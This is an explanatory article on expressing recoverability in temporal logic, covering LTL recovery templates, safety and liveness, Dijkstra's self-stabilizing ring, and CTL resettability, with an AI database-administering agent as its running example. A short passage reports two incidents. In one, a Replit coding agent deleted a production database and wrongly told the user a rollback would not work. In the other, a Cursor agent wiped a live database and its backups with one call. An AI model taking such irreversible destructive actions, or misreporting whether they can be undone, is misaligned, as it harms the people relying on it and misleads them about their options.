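# Specifying recoverability in temporal logic: resilience, bounded recovery and self-stabilization

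## Violations, recovery and the temporal logic used to describe them

Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for describing how conditions change while a system runs. Engineers use it to write specifications, which state exactly what a program, robot or chip must always do or must eventually do. Software can then check a design or a running system against the specification. The most familiar specifications forbid something outright, such as a self-driving car leaving its lane. A specification like this is either satisfied or violated, so a car that drifts over the line for half a second and comes back violates it just as much as one that ends up in a ditch.

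For many systems, it is too coarse to judge a run only by whether it ever violates a requirement. *An STL-based Formulation of Resilience in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2022) uses lane keeping as its example. Because the technology is imperfect and a neighbouring vehicle may crowd the car, some short departures from the lane are bound to happen. A sensible requirement is that the car returns quickly and then stays in its lane for as long as possible. Temporal logic can express such requirements in several ways, and a run that satisfies one formula can violate another.

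### States, traces and four operators

A specification requires a mathematical model of the system. The usual model consists of states, the situations the system can be in, and transitions, the single steps from one state to the next. A trace is one run of the system, written as the sequence of states it passes through. Traces are infinite by convention, even for programs that stop. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) makes the trace of such a program infinite by repeating its final state forever.

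Formulas refer to conditions that are true or false in each state, not to the states themselves, so a trace can also be written as a record of which conditions hold at each position. Here φ is the condition that should hold, such as "the service works and its data are intact". A violation is any moment when φ is false, and recovery is the return from a violation to a moment when φ holds.

Linear temporal logic (LTL) combines such conditions with "and", "or", "not" and four temporal operators.

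| Formula | Reading |
|---|---|
| Xφ ("next") | φ holds at the next position |
| Fφ ("eventually") | φ holds now or at some later position |
| Gφ ("always") | φ holds now and at every later position |
| φ U ψ ("until") | ψ holds now or later, and φ holds at every position before that |

*Spanning the Spectrum from Safety to Liveness* (Faran and Kupferman, 2016) takes only X and U as basic temporal operators. "Eventually φ" (Fφ) abbreviates "true U φ", and "always φ" (Gφ) abbreviates "not eventually not φ". Operators can be nested, and their order affects the meaning. GFφ means that at every position, φ holds then or later, so φ holds infinitely often. FGφ means that φ holds at every position from some point onward.

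### An agent that looks after a database

Suppose an AI agent administers a company's database. Four states are enough to describe what can go wrong.

| State | Situation | Does φ hold? | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | normal service | yes | N, C, B |
| C | service misconfigured, data intact | no | C, N |
| B | data deleted, backup exists | no | B, N, L |
| L | data deleted, no backup | no | L |

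In state C, somebody can correct the setting or leave it alone at any step. In state B, somebody can restore the backup, which leads to N, but the backup can also expire or a second careless command can delete it, and either event leads to L. Nothing leads out of L, so it is an absorbing state. C and B are recoverable states, meaning that some path from each leads back to φ. No such path exists from L, so reaching L is an irreversible failure.

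Four traces will serve as test cases, with positions counted from 0:

- T1 = N C N N …, a misconfiguration that somebody fixes at the next step.
- T2 = N B B B N N …, a deletion, three positions without data, then a restored backup.
- T3 = N C C C …, a misconfiguration that anybody could fix and nobody ever does.
- T4 = N B L L …, a deletion followed by the loss of the backup.

T1 is a minor disruption, whereas T4 might end the company. Gφ is nevertheless false on all four traces because φ fails at position 1 in each, and nothing later in a trace can make Gφ true. The only trace of this system that satisfies Gφ is the one that stays in N for ever.

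After the first violation, Gφ is false whatever the agent does next, so a designer who works from Gφ alone has no guidance about how the agent should behave in C or B. For example, Gφ is false whether the agent restores the backup or deletes it.

### Three templates for recovery

The obvious repair is to require every violation to end. In LTL this is G(¬φ → Fφ), often called the progress template, which requires that whenever φ is false, it holds at some later position. Because F ("eventually") includes the present, the formula is equivalent to GFφ. T1 and T2 satisfy it, but T3 and T4 do not.

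The weakness of the progress template is that "eventually" sets no time limit, so an agent that restores the database after eleven years still satisfies it. Heim and Dimitrova illustrate the problem in *Taming Large Bounds in Synthesis from Bounded-Liveness Specifications*, where software automatically builds a controller from a specification for the front door of an office building. The door must stay locked at night and unlocked otherwise, and if there is a fire, it should eventually open. The resulting controller satisfies every clause, but if a fire starts at night, it doesn't open the door until the start of the next day.

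The deadline template is therefore G(¬φ → F≤k φ), where F≤k φ means that φ holds now or within the next k steps. It can still be written in LTL, since F≤2 φ, for example, is shorthand for φ ∨ Xφ ∨ XXφ. For large bounds, however, the expanded formula becomes very large, which is the problem Heim and Dimitrova set out to solve. The template allows φ to be false at no more than k positions in a row. In T2 the violation begins at position 1 and φ returns at position 4, three steps later, so T2 fails the deadline k = 2 and meets the deadline k = 3.

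The number k counts transitions, and the modeller decides how long a transition lasts. A value of k = 3 might mean four seconds if each step is one command from the agent, but it means three days if each step is a nightly maintenance cycle. Logics for real-valued signals define deadlines on a time axis, but someone still has to choose how long those deadlines are.

Neither progress nor a deadline constrains durability, meaning how long φ stays true after a recovery. In a run that alternates N C N C N C forever, each violation ends after one step, so the run meets even the deadline k = 1, yet the service is broken half the time. Chen and colleagues criticize the progress template for this reason, since it does not require φ to hold for any extended period.

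The stability template, FGφ, requires the most extreme form of durability: from some position onward, φ must never fail again. The alternating run does not satisfy it. But FGφ sets no deadline for recovery and no limit on the number of violations before φ holds permanently, so a run that stays in B for a million steps and then returns to N for good satisfies it. A specification can conjoin stability with a deadline, which bounds the length of each violation and requires violations to end eventually, but the system may still alternate between violation and recovery for a very long time first.

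| Formula | T1 | T2 | T3 | T4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gφ | false | false | false | false |
| G(¬φ → Fφ) | true | true | false | false |
| G(¬φ → F≤2 φ) | true | false | false | false |
| G(¬φ → F≤3 φ) | true | true | false | false |
| FGφ | true | true | false | false |

### Why no formula over φ separates T3 from T4

The last two columns of the table are identical because φ is true at the first step of both T3 and T4 and false at every later step. No template that depends only on the truth value of φ at each step can distinguish them.

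The truth of an LTL formula depends only on this record. A bare condition depends on the record at the current position, X on the record from the next position onward, and U on the record from the current position to wherever its second condition comes true. "And", "or" and "not" add no new information. Working up through the formula one operator at a time therefore shows that two traces with the same record satisfy exactly the same formulas. The same limit applies to any linear-time specification, meaning one that judges single traces, because it sorts records into acceptable and unacceptable ones, and T3 and T4 have the same record. If only φ goes into the record, no such specification can distinguish a failure that could have been repaired from one that could not.

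One solution is to record a second condition, "lost", which is true only in L. T1 and T2 then satisfy both parts of the combined requirement G¬lost ∧ GFφ, T3 fails only GFφ, and T4 fails both, so G¬lost distinguishes T3 from T4. This may be all an engineer needs for a system with four well-understood states.

But L counts as irreversible in the formula only because someone labelled it "lost". T3 also doesn't show that repair was possible. If the transition from C to N were deleted from the model, T3 would be exactly the same sequence of states, even though C would then be as irreversible as L. Expressing the difference directly requires branching-time operators, which also describe what could have happened from each state.

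Two incidents with real databases suggest that getting the label right is harder than it looks. Fortune (2025) reported that a coding agent from the company Replit had deleted data from a production database and told the user that a rollback would not work. The user then recovered the data by hand. In the terms of the example, the system was in B, but the agent's output described it as L.

People also misjudged the second incident, at PocketOS, which sells software to car rental businesses and ran its database on the cloud platform Railway. According to Jacobs (2026), in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, an agent in the coding tool Cursor deleted the live database with a single call to Railway's interface. The call also deleted the backups, which were on the same storage volume. The best remaining copy was three months old, and the company began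 to reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Tom's Hardware reports that Railway first indicated that it could not recover the data or any backups, but later restored the data, apparently in full. Railway keeps disaster backups in addition to the ones its users see, and its chief executive confirmed in 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026) that his team had restored the data 30 minutes after he connected with the founder of PocketOS.

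So the run had the shape of T2, and it looked like T4 only because the customer had overlooked a set of backups. A specification cannot prevent this mistake, because software checks the specification against a world model (a mathematical description of the system and its surroundings), and a forgotten backup is missing from that model. A backup that has silently failed causes the opposite and more dangerous error, in which a state is labelled B in the model but is really L.

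Whether restoring the three-month-old copy counts as recovery depends on φ. If φ requires only that the service runs, it does. If φ also requires the last three months of bookings, restoring the old copy doesn't satisfy φ, and with no other backup the system would have been in L.

### Safety, liveness and the effect of a deadline

Computer scientists divide specifications into safety and liveness properties, and recovery formulas include both kinds. Informally, a safety property requires that some bad thing never happen, and a liveness property requires that some good thing eventually happen.

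The exact definitions of safety and liveness use bad prefixes, which are finite sequences that no continuation can turn into a satisfying trace. A property is a safety property if every trace that violates it has a bad prefix, and a liveness property if it has no bad prefixes. Gφ is a safety property because any prefix that contains a violation of φ is bad. GFφ and FGφ are liveness properties because any finite prefix can be followed by a continuation in which φ always holds, and the resulting trace satisfies both.

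Many specifications mix safety and liveness. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, and G¬lost ∧ GFφ from above has this form. Faran and Kupferman measure the mixture by the probability that a random violating trace has a bad prefix. This "safety level" is 1 for every safety property that some trace violates and 0 for every liveness property. For φ ∧ FGφ, which requires the system to start correctly and eventually to stay correct, the level is one half, because a random trace starts with φ false half the time and only traces that start this way have a bad prefix.

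The division determines what a monitor can detect. A monitor is a program that observes a run and reports whether it satisfies the specification. *Reactive Safety* (2011) points out that a monitor can check safety properties at runtime, but no finite observation can show that a run has violated a liveness property. *Quantitative safety and liveness* (Henzinger, Mazzocchi and Sarac, 2023) also classifies properties by whether a finite prefix can falsify them. With T3 and the progress template, a monitor that has observed a million consecutive positions in C still cannot report a violation, because the next state might be N.

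Safety and liveness properties also require different proofs about a design. A safety proof typically shows by induction that no transition leads from a good situation to a bad one. A liveness proof needs a ranking function, which assigns each state a value that must keep falling until the good thing happens. The database as drawn has no ranking function for recovery, because C can follow C, B can follow B, and L leads only to itself. If the designer restricts the agent so that it always repairs a misconfiguration, and always restores a backup, at the next step, then L is unreachable, and ranking C and B at 1 and N at 0 completes the proof.

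Adding a deadline turns recovery from a liveness property into a safety property. In Heim and Dimitrova's construction, applied to T2 with k = 2, the condition φ is false at position 1, so the agent has the obligation F≤2 φ. Because positions 1 and 2 are both B, the obligation becomes F≤1 φ at position 2 and F≤0 φ at position 3, where φ must hold immediately. Position 3 is also B, so φ is false there. The prefix N B B B is therefore a bad prefix, and a monitor can report the violation at once. Faran and Kupferman's example of a safety specification, which requires every message the system sends to be acknowledged in the next cycle, has the same structure with a deadline of one step.

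Henzinger (1992) observed in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later* that, for real-time systems, requiring something good to happen eventually is a classical liveness property, but adding a time limit gives the requirement many characteristics of safety. He attributes this to the "liveliness" of time. A deadline in seconds can expire only if the clock keeps running, and people who write such specifications assume it will. This assumption is built into LTL because each position in the trace is one tick.

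However, once a deadline is missed, the formula is permanently false, so a late recovery gets the same verdict as no recovery. For k = 2, N B B B is a bad prefix even though T2 returns to N at the next position. This is the same problem as with Gφ, delayed by k steps. A larger k makes it rarer but also delays every alarm.

Alpern and Schneider describe the bad thing that a safety property forbids as "irremediable", and Faran and Kupferman write that after a safety violation "there is no way to 'fix' the computation". Both remarks concern the verdict on the trace, not the state of the system. N C is a bad prefix for Gφ, although C is the easiest state in the example to repair. Conversely, N B L is not a bad prefix for GFφ, because the definition allows any sequence of states as a continuation, including a jump from L back to N that the real database cannot make.

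The backup in T4 was lost at position 2, but with the deadline k = 3, a monitor that records only φ does not report a violation until position 4. It would have reported the same violation at the same position if the run had stayed in B throughout, with a backup ready to restore.

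## Self-stabilizing systems: returning from any state

Every trace in the database example starts in N, where nothing has gone wrong yet. A self-stabilizing system, however, must reach a good state by itself from any starting state, and then stay in good states.

Self-stabilization comes from distributed computing, where several machines must cooperate although each can read only its own memory and its neighbours'. In *Self-stabilizing systems in spite of distributed control*, Dijkstra (1974) wrote that the designs of this kind that he knew could, and usually did, "remain so forever" once they were in an erroneous state. As far as he knew, it had been an open question for more than a year whether any nontrivial self-stabilizing system could exist. He settled it with three examples, all rings of machines.

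### Dijkstra's ring

In the first example, n machines, numbered 0 to n − 1, form a ring. Each stores a number from 0 to K − 1, where K is at least n. A machine is "privileged" when the rules allow it to change its number. In practice the privilege might be permission to use a shared channel, which only one machine should have at a time. Machine 0 follows a different rule from the rest:

- Machine 0 is privileged when its number equals that of its left neighbour, machine n − 1. Its move adds 1 to its number, or returns it to 0 if it was K − 1.
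- Any other machine is privileged when its number differs from its left neighbour's. Its move copies the neighbour's number.

If several machines are privileged, an imaginary scheduler, which Dijkstra calls the daemon, selects one to move. It may select them in any order, so a proof must hold for every order. The legitimate states are those in which exactly one machine is privileged.

With three machines and K = 3, a state is three numbers, one for each machine. The table shows every possible first move from two illegitimate states.

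| Start | Privileged machines | Machine that moves | Next state | Privileged now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,2,1) | 1 and 2 | 1 | (0,0,1) | 2 |
| (0,2,1) | 1 and 2 | 2 | (0,2,2) | 1 |
| (0,1,0) | 0, 1 and 2 | 0 | (1,1,0) | 2 |
| (0,1,0) | 0, 1 and 2 | 1 | (0,0,0) | 0 |
| (0,1,0) | 0, 1 and 2 | 2 | (0,1,1) | 1 |

Whatever the daemon selects, one move leaves a single privilege, which then travels round the ring: (0,0,1) leads to (0,0,0), then (1,0,0), (1,1,0), (1,1,1) and so on. Other starting states can need a second move, but none in this small ring needs more than two. For example, from (0,2,0), a move by machine 0 gives (1,2,0), where machines 1 and 2 are both privileged, so another move is needed.

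No machine has to detect that the state is illegitimate. Machine 1 reads its own 2 and its neighbour's 0 in both (0,2,1) and (0,2,2), so it makes the same move in each, although only the first state is illegitimate. The ring has no separate recovery mode, and its ordinary rules return it to a legitimate state.

The argument for larger rings has two parts. First, machine 0 must always eventually move. *Implicit Rankings for Verifying Liveness Properties in First-Order Logic* (Lotan and Shoham, 2024) gives a ranking function for this step, using a simplified model of the ring. Each privileged machine i other than machine 0 contributes n − i, the number of places its privilege must travel to reach machine 0. When such a machine moves, it loses its privilege and only its right neighbour can gain one, so the sum falls by at least 1. Some machine is always privileged, because if no other machine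 is, all the numbers are equal and machine 0 is privileged. The sum can't fall forever, so machine 0 eventually moves.

Second, the other n − 1 machines hold at most n − 1 different numbers, so at least one of the K numbers is missing from them. They only copy, so a missing number can enter the ring only at machine 0, which reaches it after enough moves. Machine 0 then can't move again until its left neighbour holds the same number. The number can get there only by being copied by every machine in between, and by then all the numbers are equal and only machine 0 is privileged.

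### Convergence and closure

Let LS be a condition that is true in exactly the legitimate states. Self-stabilization consists of two requirements:

- Convergence, F LS: the system eventually reaches a legitimate state.
- Closure, G(LS → G LS): once it is in a legitimate state, it stays in legitimate states.

Every trace from every possible state must satisfy both. Faghih, Bonakdarpour and colleagues (2018) write closure as LS → X LS in *Automated Synthesis of Distributed Self-Stabilizing Protocols*, which is equivalent because every state is a possible starting state. The ring satisfies closure because when the only privileged machine moves, it loses its privilege and can affect only its right neighbour's, so at most one privilege is left.

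A trace that satisfies both formulas also satisfies FG LS, which is the stability template with LS in place of φ. Self-stabilization further requires FG LS to hold from every state. In this strict sense, a state is recoverable if every path the daemon can produce from it leads back to LS.

A self-stabilizing system may recover to a different legitimate state from the one it was in before the fault. If a fault changes (0,0,0) to (0,2,1), for example, the ring may settle in (0,2,2), where machine 1 has the privilege that machine 0 had before. This is harmless in the ring, where any legitimate state is as good as another. It would be unacceptable in a database of customer bookings, which could recover to a legitimate state with the wrong bookings.

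### Faults as starting states

The two formulas don't mention faults. A transient fault is one that disturbs the system for a while and then stops, such as a burst of memory corruption. It may change the machines' numbers, but it still leaves some combination of numbers, and once it stops, the system behaves exactly as if it had started there. A proof that covers every starting state therefore covers every such fault, however large. *A Framework for Certified Self-Stabilization* (Altisen, Corbineau and Devismes, 2017) states that a self-stabilizing algorithm withstands any finite number of transient faults, with no assumptions about their nature or extent.

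The word "finite" matters because each new fault can undo the repair. If something resets the three-machine ring to (0,2,1) after every move, the ring keeps returning to a state with two privileged machines, even though it would converge if left alone. A system can still tolerate recurring faults if the gaps between them are long enough for it to recover, and it then works correctly for the rest of each gap.

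The proof also assumes that faults change only the variables, not the rules. If a machine in Dijkstra's ring stops permanently, it blocks the ring because the privilege can't get past it.

The machines also can never finish and switch off, because a fault may occur at any later time. In *Introducing the Self-Stabilizing SLEEPING Model*, Johnen and Rabie (2026) try to reduce the energy the machines use by letting them sleep through most rounds. But the longer a machine sleeps, the later the system detects the damage and begins to repair it.

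### A path back and a time limit

Mohamed Gouda's weak stabilization is much weaker than self-stabilization. It keeps closure but requires only that some path lead from each state to LS, so the system may still loop outside LS forever. As Faghih and colleagues note, LTL cannot express this kind of convergence, because a trace such as T3 doesn't show whether a path back to LS existed. The branching-time formula AG EF LS can express it.

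Researchers turned to weaker notions partly because the strong one is sometimes impossible to achieve, for example when identical machines without names have to elect a leader. (Dijkstra's crucial discovery, by his own account, was that his machines could not all be identical.) Weak stabilization can also be much easier to prove. Rickmann (2015), in *Topological Self-Stabilization with Name-Passing Process Calculi*, studied an algorithm in which the nodes of a network arrange themselves into an ordered list by sending messages. She proved that a path to the ordered list exists from every starting configuration. She proved the stronger property, that every run reaches the list, only for two special cases, but she gives strong arguments that it holds in general.

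The other notion is stabilization time. F LS sets no deadline, and Dijkstra's definition requires convergence only "after a finite number of moves". For a finite system with an unrestricted daemon, convergence still implies a bound. A run that avoided LS for longer than the number of illegitimate states would visit one of them twice, and the daemon could repeat that loop forever. The three-machine ring has 12 illegitimate states, so this argument gives a bound of 12 moves, while the true worst case is 2.

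*Introducing Speculation in Self-Stabilization* (Dubois and Guerraoui, 2013) defines stabilization time as the largest number of steps a protocol takes to stabilize in any run that a given daemon allows, so it depends on the daemon. Dijkstra's ring needs a number of steps proportional to n² if the daemon may select any set of privileged machines at each step, but only n steps if all privileged machines always move together. A restricted daemon can still be slower from a particular start. From (0,1,0), one move by a single machine was enough, but moving all privileged machines at once takes n = 3 steps, through (1,0,1) and (2,1,0) to the legitimate state (2,2,1).

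A designer who needs a deadline for recovery has to add it. Faghih and colleagues cap the number of recovery steps at w, which in effect replaces F LS with the deadline formula F≤w LS. The k-stabilizing shields of later work also have a number in their name, but they have only the word "stabilizing" in common with Dijkstra's property.

### What the system may do while it recovers

Self-stabilization does not restrict how the system behaves while it recovers. For example, while two machines in the ring are privileged, both may write to the shared channel and garble each other's messages.

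*Designing masking fault-tolerance via nonmasking fault-tolerance* (Arora and Kulkarni, 1998) distinguishes two kinds of tolerance. A program with masking tolerance continues to satisfy its specification while faults occur. A nonmasking program guarantees only that, when the faults stop, it converges to states from which it satisfies the specification again. Rickmann, following a scheme by Felix Gärtner, classifies these two and a third kind, fail-safe tolerance, by whether they preserve safety and liveness. Masking tolerance preserves both. Nonmasking tolerance preserves liveness but may give up safety. Fail-safe tolerance preserves safety but may give up liveness, as when a system shuts down rather than do something dangerous.

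Self-stabilization is nonmasking, so it guarantees eventual recovery but not safety before then, which is the wrong guarantee when harm is irreversible. A fail-safe database agent that stops all writes after an error may leave the service down indefinitely, but it won't delete the backup. A nonmasking agent brings the service back, but until then the definition permits anything the model allows, including damage to things outside the model.

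Faghih and colleagues treat two stricter variants that limit this freedom. Under monotonic stabilization, each machine may change its output at most once during recovery, so the system can't go back and forth. Ideal stabilization goes further and requires every state to be legitimate, which is possible for some problems with a suitable encoding. For three machines in a line, each with a single bit, they found a way to interpret the bits so that each of the eight combinations gives exactly one leader, and corrupting the bits can't produce two leaders or none. They found no solution for four machines in a line using the same approach.

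### Building and proving self-stabilizing protocols

Dijkstra left the proofs out of his paper, and such proofs are easy to get wrong. Faghih and colleagues avoid the problem by having software construct the protocol. The user supplies the network, meaning which variables each machine can read and write, and an LTL description of correct behaviour. For the token ring, correct behaviour means that exactly one machine holds the token and that the token passes to the next machine at each step. Earlier methods also needed an explicit formula for LS, which is hard to write. Even for three machines of Dijkstra's three-state protocol, it is a page-wide expression in modular arithmetic.

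The method encodes the whole problem as constraints for a solver, which searches for the moves and for LS together. To ensure convergence, the solver must give each state a natural number that rises with every move from a state outside LS, and every state outside LS must have some move. Because there are only finitely many states, the numbers can't rise forever, so every run reaches LS. The numbering is a ranking function that increases instead of decreasing.

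Given three machines with three values each, the solver produced exactly the rules of the ring above in 4.21 seconds. Four machines took 748.81 seconds, although the number of states grew only from 27 to 81. Requiring only weak stabilization cut the two times to 1.91 and 100.03 seconds. The same method built a version of Raymond's algorithm, which passes a token around a tree, in 0.84 seconds for three machines and 16.07 seconds for four. The largest reported cases have six machines.

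If the solver finds no solution, none exists for that network and those variables. For one problem on one-way rings, it found monotonic protocols for four and six machines and showed that there were none for three or five (with one machine moving at a time). Faghih and colleagues suggest that patterns like this in results for small networks may point a human designer to a general theorem.

Results for networks of any size need a different kind of proof. Lotan and Shoham verified all three of Dijkstra's protocols for rings of every finite size. In their method, a human supplies the ranking argument and a solver checks that each move reduces the rank.

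PADEC, a library for the proof assistant Coq, takes more work but covers arbitrary networks. The user writes the proof and Coq checks every step. Altisen and colleagues first used it on part of an algorithm that groups the nodes of a network into clusters, in a development of about 17,560 lines. Verimag's *PADEC* documentation also contains a proof for Dijkstra's first ring, with a bound on the number of steps and a worst-case run showing that the bound is exact. *Certified Round Complexity of Self-Stabilizing Algorithms* (Altisen, Corbineau and Devismes, 2023) later addressed stabilization time in rounds, the more usual unit.

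*Revisited Convergence of Dolev et al's BFS Spanning Tree Algorithm* (Altisen and Bozga, 2025) proves that every run of the algorithm ends with a correct tree of shortest routes to one node, the root. The root sets its distance to 0. Every other node repeatedly sets its distance to one more than the smallest distance among its neighbours, then chooses as its parent a neighbour that is one step closer to the root. Earlier proofs either assumed a fair daemon, a scheduler that can't forever ignore a node that is ready to move, or argued by contradiction using a known limit on the size of the network. The new proof, about 5,155 lines long, needs neither assumption. It defines a quantity that every step reduces, so no run can go on forever, and shows that the algorithm stops only when the tree is correct.

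### The database

To apply the definition to the database, the modeller must first separate the system's own transitions from faults. Suppose the faults are N → C (a mistake in the settings), N → B (a careless deletion) and B → L (the loss of the backup). The system's own transitions are then N → N, C → C, C → N, B → B, B → N and L → L. N is the only legitimate state, and closure holds because the system's only transition from N leads back to N.

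Without a fairness assumption, convergence fails even in C, because a run may continue forever without anyone correcting the setting. Fairness excludes such runs by requiring that somebody eventually makes a repair if one remains possible at every step. Every run from C or B then reaches N, though with no limit on how long this takes. No repair is possible in L, so fairness doesn't help there, and L alone prevents both convergence and weak convergence.

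The fairness assumption distinguishes T3 from T4. It excludes T3, which continues C C C … after its fault. It allows T4, which continues L L L … after its two faults and never reaches N. φ is true at the same steps in both traces, but fairness depends on which repairs were available at each step, and that can't be determined from φ.

B satisfies convergence only if B → L is labelled a fault. If backups expire on a schedule, their loss is part of normal operation, so B → L is one of the system's own transitions. The backup may then expire before anybody restores it, and B also fails convergence, although a path from B back to N still exists.

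No protocol can make the database self-stabilizing if faults can destroy its backup. In their spanning tree example, Altisen and Bozga treat each node's list of neighbours and the identity of the root as constant inputs, which no state of the model can corrupt, so the nodes can always recompute the tree from them. The database can recover lost bookings only from its backup, which serves as the constant input in state B but is gone in L. A modeller can remove L from the model by declaring the backup incorruptible, but faults could still destroy a real backup.

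Self-stabilization therefore rules out irreversible failure across the whole state space, but it does not classify individual failures. In a self-stabilizing system, every violation ends once the faults stop, so no failure is irreversible. A system with even one state it can't recover from, like the database, is not self-stabilizing, and the property does not distinguish it from a system that can't recover from any violation.

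## The reset property: whether a way back exists

Self-stabilization is a property of a whole system. Branching-time logics can also classify individual states, using two path quantifiers. Aψ is true in a state if every path from that state satisfies ψ, and Eψ is true if at least one does.

Computation tree logic (CTL) puts one of these quantifiers directly before each temporal operator. According to *Reactive Synthesis* (Khalimov, 2018), Emerson and Clarke introduced CTL in 1981, partly because checking LTL takes a lot of computation and partly to describe a system's structure as well as its runs.

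| Formula | True in a state if |
|---|---|
| EXφ | φ holds in some possible next state |
| EFφ | some path from the state reaches φ |
| AFφ | every path from the state reaches φ |
| AGφ | φ holds in every state that any path can reach |

AG EFφ combines two of them. It holds when, from every reachable state, some path leads back to a state where φ holds. If φ is "the system is in its reset state", the formula means that the system can always be reset. Bloem, Schewe and Khalimov call this resettability in *CTL\* Synthesis via LTL Synthesis* (2017). Weak stabilization, from the previous section, uses the same formula with LS in place of φ.

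### Marking the states that have a way back

Software evaluates EFφ by working backwards. In the database, φ holds only in N, so the computation starts with {N}. It then adds every state with a transition into the set, namely C and B. Another round adds nothing, because L's only transition leads back to L. So EFφ is true in N, C and B and false in L. A "recoverable state" here means a state in which EFφ is true.

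AG EFφ is true if every reachable state is in that set. For the database it is false from N, C and B, since each of them can lead to L. EFφ is therefore the part of the formula that distinguishes C and B from L, and AG requires it to hold in every reachable state. If the designer removes the transition from B to L, L becomes unreachable and AG EFφ is true.

The same test separates T3 from T4. EFφ is true at every position of T3 = N C C C …, although φ is true only at the first. On T4 = N B L L …, EFφ is false from position 2 onward. CTL requires a quantifier before G, but CTL\*, a larger logic that Emerson and Halpern introduced in 1986, does not. In CTL\* the path formula G EFφ is true on T1, T2 and T3 and false on T4.

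These verdicts match the earlier ones from G¬lost, but nobody has to label L by hand, because software can compute "lost" as ¬EFφ from the transitions. If the designer deletes the transition from C to N, EFφ becomes false in C and G EFφ becomes false on T3. A monitor that observes the states and has the model can also report the failure in T4 at position 2, when the backup disappears, whereas the monitor with the deadline k = 3 could not report it until position 4.

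Like weak stabilization, AG EFφ requires that a path back to φ exists, but not that the system follows it. The formula is weaker than the progress template, because if every trace satisfies GFφ, then from every reachable state some path returns to φ. It is useful where progress can't be guaranteed, as with a reset button, whose designer can guarantee that pressing it works but not that anyone will press it.

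### Why LTL cannot express it

Bloem, Schewe and Khalimov state without proof that LTL cannot express resettability. Two systems, each with two states N and C, are enough to prove it. Both systems start in N, where φ holds, and φ is false in C.

- System P has the transitions N → N, N → C, C → C and C → N.
- System Q is P without the transition C → N.

P satisfies AG EFφ because C has a transition to N. Q does not, because its runs can enter C but cannot leave it.

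Suppose some LTL formula ψ expressed AG EFφ, so that a system satisfied ψ exactly when it satisfied AG EFφ. A system satisfies an LTL formula when all its traces do. P satisfies AG EFφ, so all traces of P would satisfy ψ. Every trace of Q is also a trace of P, since deleting a transition can only remove traces, so all traces of Q would satisfy ψ too. Q would then have to satisfy AG EFφ, which it doesn't. So no LTL formula expresses AG EFφ.

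Unlike the earlier argument about T3 and T4, this one doesn't depend on the record containing only φ. Even if the record identifies the state at every position, the traces of Q are still among those of P. The proof covers every linear-time specification, in LTL or any other language, because its only assumption about ψ is that a system must satisfy it on all traces.

An engineer with only an LTL tool can still test whether φ is reachable from a given state by checking whether G¬φ holds on all traces from that state. If G¬φ fails, the counterexample shows a path back to a state where φ holds. Testing AG EFφ this way requires repeating the check for every reachable state.

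CTL also cannot express some properties that LTL can, and Bloem and colleagues describe the two logics as incomparable. The standard example is the stability template, FGφ. Suppose a system can stay for ever in a state N, where φ holds, or leave it once for a bad state and then go to a state M, where φ holds permanently. Every trace satisfies FGφ. The nearest CTL formula, AF AGφ, is false because a run that stays in N can always still leave, so it never reaches a state from which φ is guaranteed to hold permanently.

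The limit also disappears when software builds the system instead of checking a finished one. Bloem and colleagues have the synthesis tool add outputs to the system. One new output, p, means "there is a way back from here", and others specify the next input needed to follow it. The requirement on them is, roughly, G(p → (Gd → F reset)), where d means that the input matches the specified one. Whenever p is true, anyone who follows the directions from then on reaches the reset state. This formula is in LTL, and a system that satisfies it exists exactly when a system that satisfies the original CTL\* formula does, though the synthesized system may be larger than necessary. For the database, such a system would display "restore the backup" in B, but it could not truthfully display any directions in L.

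### A way back within k steps

EFφ sets no limit on the length of the way back. Özkan and Würdemann (2021), in *Resilience of Well-structured Graph Transformation Systems*, add one. Their property requires that whenever the system reaches a state where BAD is true, some path of at most k steps leads to a state where SAFE is true. In CTL:

AG(BAD → (SAFE ∨ EX SAFE ∨ EX EX SAFE ∨ … )), with at most k EXs in a row.

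The explicit resilience problem is to decide whether the property holds for a given k, and the bounded resilience problem is to decide whether it holds for some k.

With BAD = ¬φ and SAFE = φ, the database fails the reset property for every k because of L. Without the transition from B to L, it passes with k = 1, since C and B are each one step from N. T2 missed the deadline k = 2 because it stays in B for three positions, but that doesn't affect this result, since the reset property measures the length of the shortest way back, while the deadline template measures how long a run takes to recover.

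In a finite system, a bound exists whenever every reachable bad state has a way back, because k can be the length of the longest of the shortest ways back. An infinite system may have no such bound. Suppose a failed service can collect a backlog of any size, the agent clears one job per step, and φ requires an empty backlog. Every state has a way back, but no single k is enough for all of them.

Both problems are undecidable in general, meaning no algorithm can answer them correctly for every system. This follows from the case where SAFE is true nowhere. The property then holds exactly when BAD is unreachable, and reachability is undecidable for infinite systems in general.

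Özkan and Würdemann prove that both problems are decidable for strongly well-structured systems. In these systems, states are ordered by size so that every infinite sequence of states contains one at least as large as an earlier one. Also, if a state can lead to another in one step, any larger state can lead in one step to a state at least as large as that other state. SAFE must stay true when a state grows (as "there is at least one item in stock" does), and BAD must stay true when a state shrinks. The backlog does not qualify, since an empty backlog stops being empty when jobs arrive.

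Their algorithm computes EFφ backward and counts the rounds. It starts with the SAFE states and in each round adds the states one step further away. The sets are infinite, so it stores only their smallest members, of which there are always finitely many. If the set first contains every reachable BAD state after k rounds, k is the smallest bound. If the set stops growing before that, no bound exists. The ordering guarantees that the set eventually stops growing. So in these systems, as in finite ones, a common bound exists whenever every reachable BAD state has some way back.

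The algorithm needs a description of the reachable states as input. Software can compute one for Petri nets, a common model in which tokens move between places, but not for every system of this type. If larger states may need several steps to match one step of a smaller state, the matching does not preserve the number of steps. Özkan and Würdemann conjecture that the problems are undecidable in that case.

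One of their examples is a supply chain with a production site, a warehouse and two shops. The system can produce an item, take it to the warehouse or ship it to a shop. The environment can buy an item from a shop or accidentally destroy one in the warehouse. SAFE requires at least one item in the warehouse and in each shop, and BAD is true directly after any environment move. A simple plan restores the stock from any situation in 17 steps, but the algorithm found a smallest bound of 6.

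Whether a system passes the test can depend on how BAD is defined. Özkan and Würdemann compare two definitions, "directly after an environment move" and "whenever SAFE is false", and give a small system that passes with k = 1 under the first and fails for every k under the second. After each environment move, one step leads back to SAFE, but a wrong move by the system itself leads to a state with no way back. The same can happen with the database. Suppose the environment causes the misconfiguration and the deletion, and the agent then destroys the backup with a second careless command. Under the first definition, C and B count as BAD and are one step from N. L does not count as BAD, because the agent's own move led there, so the database passes with k = 1 although it can end in L.

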